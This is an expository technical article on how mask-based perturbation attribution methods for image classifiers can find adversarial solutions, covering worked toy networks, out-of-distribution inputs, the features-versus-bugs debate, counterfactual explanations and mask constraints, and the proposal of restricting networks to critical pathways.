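# Adversarial solutions in perturbation-based attribution, and restricting the network to critical pathways as a remedy

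## Mask explanations, adversarial solutions and critical pathways

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a neural network's response to one particular input by changing parts of the input, running the network again and recording how the output changes. The result, called an attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. For photographs, the scores form an image known as an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. Many of these methods search for the most informative change, but the search can instead find a change that exploits a flaw in the network, so that the map marks pixels the network never relied on. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) suggested in passing that restricting the network to the neurons that mattered for that input could remedy this.

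People want attributions because a network can give correct answers for bad reasons. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes how interpretability methods revealed that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs relied on features outside the lungs, including the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. An incorrect attribution map could hide such a fault or indicate one that doesn't exist.

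### From one photograph to a mask

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a robin. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the photograph is a list of more than 150,000 numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). The network turns that list into one score per class, and the score for "robin" is highest. To find which pixels were responsible, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, start from the expectation that if one deletes regions of the picture, the answer should stay "robin" until the deletion removes the bird.

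Deleting is harder than it sounds. The network needs a number at every pixel, and any number is some colour, so the explainer can only replace. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the edited picture e as

e = m·x + (1 − m)·r

where x is the original image, r is a reference image that supplies the replacement, and m is the mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1. A pixel with m = 1 keeps its original value. A pixel with m = 0 takes the value of the reference image, and anything between is a blend: if the original brightness is 0.8, the reference is 0.5 and m is 0.25, the edited pixel has brightness 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. Some methods give each region one mask value, some give each pixel one. Wagner and colleagues go further and give each pixel three, one per colour channel, which lets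 the mask register colour as evidence. Their masks for school buses kept the yellow, and their masks for minivans mostly kept edges. When they then swapped the colour channels, 83.3% of the minivans that the network had got right kept their label, and only 8.3% of the school buses did. So the masks had picked up something real about the network, at least there (the samples were small, 21 minivans and 42 buses).

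The choice of reference image matters. Common choices are a constant colour, noise, a blurred copy of the photograph, or content filled in by a generative model, and each can add information while removing it. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of painting a region plain green. The network may treat the green as grass, which raises the score for "giraffe". Blurring adds less new information but also removes less, especially from pictures that are already mostly smooth, such as a seashore or a mountain range. Wagner and colleagues prefer the average colour of the training data, a flat grey, because the network's prediction on it favours no class strongly.

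### Three searches

With the formula in hand, "which pixels mattered?" becomes a search for a mask. Write f_c(e) for the network's score for class c on the edited image, and ‖m‖₁ for the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the original survives. Fong and Vedaldi define a deletion search, which looks for the smallest removal that brings the score down:

minimise λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(e)

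The first term charges for every bit of the picture removed, the second for any score that remains, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between them. Their preservation search looks for the least one can keep while the score holds up:

minimise λ·‖m‖₁ − f_c(e)

Both start, in Wagner and colleagues' version, from a mask of all ones, that is, from the untouched photograph. The generation search has the same goal as preservation and starts at the other end. The mask is all zeros, the network sees only the reference image, and the search adds pieces of the photograph until the network again gives a high score for "robin". (There is also a counterpart to deletion that starts from the blank and adds whatever does not support the class. Wagner and colleagues call it repression.)

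Deletion and preservation can select different pixels. Dabkowski and Gal call the two results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. In their photograph of seals, a small patch showing part of one face and its whiskers is enough for the network to predict "seal" with over 90% confidence. The region needed to destroy the prediction was much larger, because any seal left visible would be enough to sustain it. Wagner and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where removing the evidence for a class generally took fewer pixels than preserving it.

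The search produces an edited image, which anyone can feed back to the network to check. Fong and Vedaldi emphasise this advantage, with some justification. For a photograph of a truck, a rival attribution method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered the score sharply. However, the check only tests whether the edited image changes the score, which is exactly what the search optimised for. A mask that changes the score through adversarial artefacts therefore passes as easily as one that identifies the features the network relies on.

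### Fixed and optimised perturbations

Some perturbation methods fix the perturbations, or the rule for drawing them, beforehand instead of running a search of this kind, and use the network's scores only to interpret the perturbations. In the oldest and most intuitive one, which Abhishek and Kamath trace to Zeiler and Fergus, the explainer slides a grey square across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. RISE, a later method, feeds the network many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the score its copy received. LIME greys out patches of similar pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs.

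That has drawbacks. The grey square must be large enough to hide a complete pattern but small enough to show where the evidence was. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that if the network relies on two regions at once and the square covers only one at a time, the map may miss both. The methods also need many runs of the network and give coarse maps. They still have the reference problem, because a drop in the score under a grey square could come from the missing pixels or from the strange new square.

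Optimised masks address several of these complaints. The mask covers the whole image, so it can perturb several regions together, and the search can adjust it pixel by pixel. Each step of gradient descent computes how the objective would respond to a small change in each mask value, then changes all the values a little in the favourable direction. Fong and Vedaldi take 300 such steps. But the network's sensitivities now shape the perturbation, and the search will make any change that improves the objective, even if it has nothing to do with the robin.

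Fong and Vedaldi ran a deletion search with a constant-colour reference on a photograph of a pole standing against the sky. The search should have removed the pole, but it left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, and the network no longer recognised the picture. Their mask for a photograph of a cup was a pattern of fine swirls along the rim. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask so faint that the edited photograph still looks like the same tabby cat, but the classifier no longer recognised it as one.

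These pictures closely resemble adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a correctly classified image that has been altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. A person may see no difference. One common way to make such an image is to compute how the class scores respond to each pixel and adjust the pixels accordingly. The mask search does nearly the same computation, except that it changes the pixels through a mask. An adversarial solution is a mask or other perturbation that meets the explainer's objective by exploiting the network, without finding evidence that the network used on the original input. Wagner and colleagues call the result "adversarial evidence" and think the generation search is particularly prone to it, because that search starts with nothing and works by adding.

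People can also attack explanations on purpose by tampering with an input or a network so that the map misleads. The failures discussed here happen without an attacker, when the explainer's own search produces a misleading map.

The usual defences against adversarial solutions make the mask smooth or coarse, or shift it randomly during the search, but this tends to lose detail. Khakzar and colleagues suggest changing the network instead, by restricting it to critical pathways.

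### Neurons, dead neurons and pathways

A neuron multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Most networks in this literature then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. A network that processes images applies the same pattern detector at many positions, and Khakzar and colleagues count each position as a separate neuron.

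A dead neuron, as the term is used here, is one whose activation is zero on the original input. Engineers sometimes use the term for a neuron that stays at zero on every input, but here a neuron can be dead on one image and active on another. Dead neurons are common. In a small network that Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran on tiny photographs in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, about half the neurons were dead on an average image. The usual interpretation is that a positive activation marks a feature that is present in the image, such as an edge or a beak, and a zero marks a feature that is absent. This interpretation is fairly generous for neurons whose function nobody has identified, but much of the case for restricting the network to critical pathways depends on it.

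A neuron that is inactive on one image may become active when the image changes, because its negative input sum may turn positive. Marks that a mask leaves in the sky, for example, may activate neurons that were inactive on the original photograph, and those neurons then contribute to the score. To defend against this, Wagner and colleagues constrain the search for a mask so that a neuron can be active on the edited image only if it was active on the original, and no more strongly.

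A pathway is a subset of a network's neurons that connects input to output. The 2021 paper studies very sparse pathways, each chosen for a single input. At 90% sparsity, a pathway leaves out nine in ten neurons. A critical pathway is a sparse pathway that encodes the input features on which the response depended. Ideally, the robin's critical pathway would include neurons for the beak and breast, and none that respond to limousines. Researchers disagree about how to choose the neurons. Khakzar and colleagues rank them by neuron contribution, an estimate of how much the response would change without each neuron's activation. They reject the older pruning objective, which is to find the fewest neurons that leave the response unchanged.

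### The suggestion and its status

In the last sentence of their 2021 paper's conclusion, Khakzar and colleagues suggest that "restricting the network to critical pathways can serve as a possible remedy" for the vulnerability of perturbation-based methods to adversarial solutions. They offer this as an example of how critical pathways might help other kinds of interpretation. They spend most of the paper arguing about how to select pathways, proving that the selected ones behave simply near the input, and using their gradients to draw attribution maps. They don't develop the proposed remedy beyond that sentence, which is worded the same in the version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, and they report no experiment that runs a mask search on a restricted network.

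In 2019, largely the same group had already written that perturbations on the full network are prone to adversarial effects, and had described Wagner and colleagues' defence as equivalent to removing the dead neurons. That description is slightly loose, because the defence also caps the activations of the remaining neurons. On this view, the 2021 suggestion goes further by removing weak contributors as well as dead neurons. The 2019 paper also tested perturbations on networks cut down in this way, which is the closest its proposers came to testing the remedy. But those perturbations were small changes added freely to the pixels, with no mask or reference image.

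In what follows, restricting the network to a critical pathway can mean any of three things. One can set every neuron outside the pathway to zero, or freeze those neurons at their values on the original image, as Khakzar and colleagues do when they compute their attribution maps. One can also run the network normally and only stop some neurons from passing gradients back to the mask search, which is close to what Wagner and colleagues do. These methods are not interchangeable. Zeroing active neurons can change the score on the original image, while freezing them keeps that score exactly but prevents them from reacting when the mask removes the pixels that feed them.

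Restricting the network to a critical pathway may block some adversarial solutions. Marks in the sky can only affect the output through some neurons, and if those neurons were inactive on the original photograph, removing them stops the marks from affecting the output. But a deletion search doesn't need to activate new neurons. It can succeed by suppressing the neurons that supported "robin", which a critical pathway keeps. If some faint pattern can suppress them without covering the bird, the restricted network may be as vulnerable to adversarial solutions as the full one.

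An explanation found by searching a restricted network may not describe the original network, whose "robin" classification the user wanted explained. The simplest form of Wagner and colleagues' defence would add a layer that clips activations to the permitted range, but they rejected it because it would change the model they were trying to explain. They filter only the gradients, so the scores in their search still come from the unaltered network. Khakzar and colleagues (2019) concede that perturbations computed on the cut-down network do not reflect the original's sensitivity to small changes, but they treat this as part of the purpose because they want to measure something less local. In their pixel-removal tests, they use the cut-down network only to draw the map, then test the effect of removing pixels on the original network. Masks from a restricted search could be checked the same way,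 which would at least catch those that work only on the restricted network.

The two aims conflict. Removing only the dead neurons doesn't change the score on the original photograph, but it leaves open every route through the active neurons. Removing more neurons may close some of these routes, but it also makes the substitute less like the network that classified the robin. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the 2019 paper settled on removing 70% of the neurons, which changed the output on the original image by 15% on average.

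## Why an optimiser finds misleading masks

A mask search can optimise its objective correctly and still produce a misleading mask. The objective does not depend on how the network processed the original photograph, so a mask that changes the score in some other way counts as a success. Two invented networks, small enough to work out by hand, show how much freedom this gives the search.

### Many small gains add up

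Start with a network that has no hidden neurons. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If w_i is the weight of pixel i, and x_i and r_i are the pixel's values in the photograph and in the reference image, then the masked image e scores

f(e) = f(r) + Σ m_i · w_i · (x_i − r_i)

Each pixel makes a fixed contribution, w_i · (x_i − r_i), and its mask value sets how much of that contribution is added to the score. Suppose the reference image scores zero and the full image has 10,000 pixels, each contributing +0.01 or −0.01 independently and with equal probability. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so the full image's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

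A preservation search with a free mask value for every pixel keeps the pixels that contribute +0.01 and drops the rest. About 5,000 pixels remain and the score is about 50, which is fifty standard deviations above what such a picture normally scores. The search reaches this score only by selecting the pixels whose contributions were positive by chance.

Random masks don't do this. If the full image scores 0, a mask that keeps each pixel with probability one half typically moves the score by about 0.5, and the best of a thousand such masks would reach only about 1.6. RISE draws its masks at random, so it is less exposed to this failure.

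If the mask can take only one value per block of 100 pixels, the contributions inside each block mostly cancel, leaving a sum with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search keeps only the blocks with positive sums. Because the sums are normally distributed, each of the 100 blocks adds an average of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.04, counting discarded blocks as zero. The expected score is therefore about 4 instead of 50. Larger blocks reduce it further, in inverse proportion to the square root of their size.

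Suppose the picture also contains a real object, four blocks in size, whose 400 pixels each contribute +0.01. At the level of single pixels, nothing distinguishes them from the roughly 4,800 background pixels that contribute +0.01 by luck. Raising the penalty λ for each pixel kept doesn't help, because all 5,200 pixels stay if λ is below 0.01 and all are removed if it is above. The basic argument for coarse or smooth masks is that grouping neighbouring pixels makes the object distinguishable from the background. Each of the object's blocks sums to 1.0, ten times the typical background block, so a penalty of 0.005 per pixel keeps the object and removes almost everything else.

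A mask can be misleading without scoring 50. If the full image scores 1 and the objective only requires keeping that score, any 100 of the positive pixels will do. A huge number of masks therefore work equally well, though each covers only one per cent of the picture and so looks like a good, short explanation. A deletion search can lower the score by 0.02 × 50 = 1 by dimming every positive pixel by 2%, a change that probably nobody would see. Dabkowski and Gal's nearly invisible mask over the tabby cat may have worked in much the same way.

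*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. With n pixels whose weights have average magnitude a, the score rises by ε·a·n. This rise grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A mask is less flexible because it can only move a pixel towards the reference image, but it can move it much further than ε.

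This attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Deep networks aren't linear, but ReLU is a straight line with one bend, and engineers favour such parts because they are easy to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore tried an attack that treats the whole network as linear around the input. One multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They don't claim that linearity explains every such error.

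Others dispute how much the number of pixels matters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that if a linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x, a change just longer than |w·x|/‖w‖ is enough to reverse the decision. In the coin-toss example, if every pixel differs from the reference by the same amount, this length is about 1% of the distance between the image and the reference. But *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the classifier's boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension, and illustrates this with images that vary in only two respects. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Tanay and Griffin, also attributes them to a boundary that tilts towards the data.

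For masks, the coin-toss calculation depends on having many free values, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels offers about 50,000. Its weak point is that it treats pixels as independent coin tosses, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong to the same things and a trained network's responses to them are not independent. A similar effect still appears in real pictures. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, show a photograph of a porcupine for which the best smooth mask that keeps about 15% of the image scores higher than the whole image. This needn't be an exploit, since the rest of the picture may hold real evidence against "porcupine", but it shows that a search can gain by leaving out the negative terms, even with a smooth mask.

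### Deleting a pixel can activate a dead neuron

A misleading mask doesn't need thousands of pixels. Take a picture with two pixels, x1 and x2, and a network with two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(3·x2 − 3·x1 − 1)

f = h1 + 2·h2

The neuron h1 responds when the two pixels together are bright enough. The neuron h2 responds when x2 is bright and x1 is dark, which makes it a crude edge detector. In the original picture both pixels are 1. There is no edge, h2 is dead, and the whole score of 1 comes from h1. With black (zero) as the reference image, there are four ways to keep or delete the pixels:

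| Pixels kept | h1 | h2 | Score f | Score with h2 held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting x1 creates an edge that was not in the original picture, which activates h2 and raises the score from 1 to 4. A preservation search that minimises the negative score plus 0.1 per kept pixel gets −0.8 for keeping both pixels and −3.9 for keeping x2 alone, so it returns x2 alone. Yet x1 and x2 had the same role in the original picture, and h1 needed both. With h2 held at zero, keeping both pixels becomes the best choice.

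The deletion search also goes wrong, though less obviously. On the full network it removes x2, which brings the score to zero, so x2 again receives all the attribution. With h2 held at zero, removing either pixel works equally well, which is the correct result.

A perturbation method without optimisation would also activate this dead neuron when it covered x1. The score would rise by 3, and the map would mark x1 as evidence against the class. Such activations are accidental without optimisation, but an optimiser selects for them because the objective rewards them.

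The example shows which mask is best, but gradient descent might not find it. If the search starts from the untouched picture with a penalty below 1 per pixel, it won't move, because dimming x1 lowers the score at first and the neuron h2 stays inactive until x1 falls below two thirds. If it starts from the blank image, both neurons are inactive, so small changes don't affect the score and give the search no direction. A real network has many neurons at varying distances from their thresholds, so there is probably a route to a misleading mask from most starting points, but the two-pixel example doesn't show this.

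Khakzar and colleagues describe the same mechanism inside the network. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can activate a neuron that was dead. They consider the resulting pathway artificial, because a dead neuron contributes nothing to the original response. By that reasoning, h2 should get no credit for the score of 1.

Holding dead neurons at zero doesn't help with the 10,000-pixel example, because that network has none. Capping the active neurons, as Wagner and colleagues also do, helps partly. Suppose the coin-toss sum feeds a hidden neuron whose activation on the full picture is 1. The cap rules out the mask that raises it to 50, but still allows a mask that keeps 100 lucky pixels and removes the other 9,900, because the neuron stays at exactly 1. A restricted network can therefore block the invented edge and still let the search choose among thousands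 of interchangeable pixels.

### Masked images lie outside the training data

Training does not stop the network from responding strongly to a picture that is nine-tenths grey, because the training set contains no such pictures. Nearly every masked image is out-of-distribution, meaning that training did not cover inputs of its kind.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine why this should spoil an explanation when the explainer removes words from a text instead of pixels from an image. They argue that for one trained network the cause of a fall in the score is clear, since somebody replaced the words and the output changed. They therefore find the usual complaint too weak. That complaint, which they trace to Hooker and co-authors, is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because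 information was missing or because the input was strange.

Hase and his co-authors base their own argument on what readers take an explanation to mean. Readers who are told that a word was important expect to find out how the network learned to use that word as evidence. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, training does little to determine the network's output, so the random initial weights and the designer's settings have more influence. The resulting explanation doesn't mean what readers suppose, and the paper calls it "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

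They illustrate this with a network that labels single words as positive or negative. Suppose an explainer replaces the word with a placeholder token that never appeared in training, then compares the two outputs. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for the placeholder. Nothing in training favoured one output for the placeholder over another, so one of the two outputs in each comparison is close to arbitrary.

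Their experiments suggest the effect is large. They removed the same randomly chosen words from the same texts in five ways, using language models trained with ten random seeds. On one sentiment dataset, replacing the removed words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the placeholder. The removed words were identical, so the difference came from the replacements. This is the text version of the reference-image problem.

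They then changed the training so that the model also learned from masked texts. For every example in a batch, they added a copy with most of the words removed and the same correct label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with and without this extra training. On SNLI, a standard language-inference dataset, they tried about a thousand random subsets of the words, holding between 5% and 50% of the text, and kept the best. The ordinary networks were 1.54 points more confident on the best subsets than on the full text, while the networks with the extra training were 15.38 points less confident. The extra training also made it harder to find words whose removal destroys the prediction, on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points. They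 conclude that out-of-distribution inputs make such objectives easier to satisfy, because subsets that push the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find.

This comes close to measuring how much of a search's success depends on strange inputs, but some of the difference may arise because the retrained networks rely on different words. For subsets that preserve the prediction, results deteriorated substantially only on SNLI. Retraining a network already in use would also change the network being explained.

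Any search strong enough to find a network's odd behaviour exposes an explanation to it, whether or not the search uses gradients. On SNLI, a search guided by gradients did much worse than random guessing. It left a drop of 17.55 points in the ordinary networks, while a thousand random subsets left none. A text has few enough words for guessing to cover a useful share of the possible subsets, but an image with 10,000 pixels has far too many, so gradients are needed there.

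Goodfellow and his co-authors fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on handwritten digits to test how confident it would be far from its training data. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit on 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. When a similar network trained on small colour photographs was given noise, about half of the mistaken identifications were frogs and none were airplanes. After a single gradient step towards "airplane", the network identified 24.7% of the noise images as airplanes, and airplane was the hardest of the ten classes to produce this way. A generation search that uses a noise reference image also begins with this kind of input. These networks were small by later standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

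One kind of network, whose neurons respond only near particular points in the input space, misidentified none of the noise. But Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deep versions of it to acceptable accuracy. They think the networks that are easy to train are also easy to mislead, which implies that explanation methods will have to work on networks that can be misled.

### The objection that adversarial patterns are features

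The argument so far has assumed that a mask is wrong if it exploits an odd sensitivity of the network, but that sensitivity may be how the network works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that predict the correct label but look meaningless to humans.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function g that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the feature is useful if y·g(x), the label times the feature, is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage non-robust features, because it rewards whatever predicts the label.

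Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry such features. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" though it looks nothing like a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

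When they chose the new classes at random, the fresh network got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they relabelled systematically, so that every dog became, say, a cat, it still got 43.7%. This version is the harder one, because everything visible in the training images points to the wrong answer. The network can only have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned held for real photographs. (In the random version, visible features can leak a small amount of information, as Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge.)

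This objection is serious for masks, because the fine swirls that Fong and Vedaldi's search drew along the rim of a cup may mark a texture on which the network depends. If so, smoothing them away replaces a true explanation with a more pleasing one. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which build human expectations into explanations hide features that are predictive for the network. They write that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks use non-robust features. Khakzar and colleagues partly agree, and warn against judging attributions by whether they fall on the object, since the network may be using non-robust features elsewhere.

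But the claim has limits, some of which are stated in the original paper. A footnote there cites Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features and from which no network can learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A real feature of the data should also affect other networks trained on similar data, while a blind spot may not. Testing suspicious masks on independently trained networks could therefore separate the two, though a real feature that only one network had learned would be mistaken for a blind spot.

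The patterns in adversarial images are not always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, their accuracy was well above chance.

A different reply seems stronger. The relabelling experiment shows that the added patterns predict "cat" across the dataset, but not that they were in the photograph of the dog before anyone added them. In the two-pixel network, h2 might be an excellent edge detector, useful on thousands of pictures, and still have contributed nothing to the score of a picture with no edge. An attribution depends on whether the original input contained the pattern, regardless of whether the pattern is a feature or a bug.

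This reply works best against masks that create something new, such as a border or a scatter of dark dots, and less well against masks that remove something faint that was already there. If a barely visible mask removes a fine texture in the tabby's fur, and the network's "tabby" score depended on that texture, the mask has found real evidence, even if it looks like an attack. Nobody can distinguish this case from an adversarial solution by looking at the mask.

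### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over a close relative of this problem. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing the nearest input that would have received a different one. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the case of a woman whose loan application a bank's algorithm refuses. She might learn that with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan she would have succeeded. She might also discover that claiming two more pets than she owns gets her the loan. The former is an explanation and the latter an attack, but the same search can find either:

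minimise d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y)

Here x′ is the altered input, y is the desired answer, and d and d′ measure distance. Replacing the distance between inputs with the size of the mask gives very nearly the deletion search.

Because counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share a formula, Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to a person, who understands "salary" but not "pixel 4,071". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

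Freiesleben thinks a definition can separate adversarial examples from counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. Suppose an image classifier were perfect. A picture of a 3 would still have a counterfactual, the nearest picture that the classifier labels a 9, and that picture would really show a 9. But there would be no adversarial examples, because the classifier is never wrong, so the two concepts can't be the same. He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest alternative, or irrelevant changes will look like causes, whereas an adversarial example can be slightly further away.

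Freiesleben's criterion works well for clear cases of deletion masks. If blur hides the truck and the network stops predicting "truck", the network is right about the edited image, and the mask is a fair counterfactual. If the tabby is still in plain view when the network stops predicting "tabby", the network is wrong, and the edited image is adversarial. Images with half the object greyed out fall between these cases. Freiesleben says some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree or the input is unrealistic, and this is surely true of many masked images.

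Checking for misclassification cannot identify misleading preservation masks, because these masks keep the network's answer the same. If a few pixels of the robin remain and the network still classifies the image as "robin", the classification is correct, but the score may come entirely from edges that the mask created. Attribution depends on whether the network reached its answer in the same way on the edited image as on the original, not just on whether the answer is correct.

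### Two meanings of fidelity

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the network correctly, but a mask can meet one of two standards of faithfulness without meeting the other. It may be faithful to the network's behaviour on masked inputs, meaning that it correctly shows what score the network gives the edited image. Or it may be faithful to the network's computation on the original image, meaning that it identifies the pixels the active neurons used to produce the answer.

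The mask that keeps only x2 is fully faithful in the behavioural sense, because the network does give the edited picture a score of 4. But it is a false account of how the original picture got its score of 1. The 100 lucky pixels also pass the behavioural check, because they sustain a score of 1, but the original computation used 10,000 pixels, most of which cancelled out.

The right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer checking whether a vehicle's camera will still detect a stop sign under stickers needs to know how the network behaves on altered inputs, including whether they activate dead neurons. If a doctor asks why a network classified a particular scan as diseased, the explanation should describe the computation that took place on that scan.

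Restricting the network is an attempt to bring the search closer to the doctor's question. In the two-pixel network, holding h2 at zero makes the two pixels share the credit equally, which matches how h1 produced the score. But it also hides the fact that x1 was keeping h2 inactive in the original picture. If x1 had been dark, the score would have been 4. Khakzar and colleagues would give h2 no credit, but a missing feature is sometimes part of the reason for an answer. A network may answer "robin" partly because nothing in the photograph activated its neurons for other birds, and once those neurons are removed, we can't tell which pixels kept them inactive.

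## What constraints on the mask achieve

The earliest remedies for misleading masks leave the network unchanged and limit how the search can alter the image. They make the mask smooth, coarse or fixed in size, fill the removed parts with plausible content, or mask edges and textures instead of pixels. Restricting the network to critical pathways would have to outperform these constraints. The main experiments on the constraints date from 2017 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, so their figures may not hold for newer designs such as vision transformers.

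### Smooth and coarse masks

Fong and Vedaldi's full method adds protections to the bare deletion search:

minimise λ₁·‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σ|∇m|^β + (average of f_c over small shifts)

The first term is the same penalty as before for removing parts of the picture. The second is total variation, the sum over all pixels of the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β (usually 3). This penalty applies only along the border of a single solid patch, but almost everywhere in a scatter of dots. The third term is the class score, averaged over shifts of up to three pixels between mask and picture. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels will fail on most of the shifts.

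The search also works on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges to 224 by 224 and blurs. With 784 free values instead of about 50,000, the search can gain much less from pixels that help by chance. It helps too that the search starts near a plausible answer, the smallest round patch in the middle of the picture whose removal takes away 99% of the score.

The swirls on the cup and the marks in the sky appeared when the optimisation ran without the full set of safeguards. According to the settings printed with the images, the swirls appeared when the penalties on the mask's size and roughness (total variation) were a tenth of their usual values. The marks in the sky appeared with both penalties at their usual values, but with a constant colour as the reference image instead of a blur. The total variation penalty at that strength evidently did not prevent the marks on its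 own. Fong and Vedaldi think that constant colours and noise cause artefacts more easily than blur because they allow sharp contrasts.

One test of whether the finished masks depended on fine detail was to blur each mask further, set its values to 0 or 1, and apply it to the picture with blur, constant colour and noise in turn. Over 5,000 images, the scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had normally used only blur. A mask that relied on one particular blend of pixels should stop working when both the mask and the type of perturbation are changed. But removing a large patch from the middle of a photograph would usually lower the score anyway, so the test is better at ruling out masks that exploit fine detail than at confirming that a mask is right.

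On images that an attack had already altered, the constrained search produced abnormal-looking masks. A classifier trained to tell these masks from masks for clean images was right 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to the attacked image restored the network's original prediction in about 41% of 5,000 cases. Coarse masks can therefore still pick up adversarial patterns that are already in the input. The constraints limit the patterns that the search can add, but they don't make the network less sensitive to such patterns.

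Constraining the mask makes it less detailed. In the pointing game, a common test of attribution maps, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named class. On about 20,000 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, Fong and Vedaldi's masks scored 37.5%. Always pointing at the centre scored 27.9%, and sliding a soft blurred disc across the picture scored 45.4%, so the optimised mask did worse than a fixed perturbation of the kind it was meant to improve on. The masks also failed on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi blame on the penalties for size and roughness.

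However, the pointing game can penalise a correct map. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network, probably because the training pictures for that class contained more spoons than jars.

### Masks of a fixed area

The terms in Fong and Vedaldi's objective measure different things, so it is hard to say what a given choice of λ₁ and λ₂ means. Fong and colleagues therefore let the user fix the area, say 10% of the picture, and search for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest score. To hold the area fixed, they sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with an ideal list r_a, which contains only zeros and ones in the right proportion:

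penalty = ‖sorted(m) − r_a‖²

For a picture of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the sorted mask values should ideally be eight zeros followed by two ones. The older penalty ‖m‖₁ treats a mask that keeps two pixels entirely and removes the rest as equal in size to a mask with the value 0.2 everywhere, because both sum to 2. The new penalty is zero for the first mask and 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6 for the second. Fong and colleagues multiply this penalty by at least 300.

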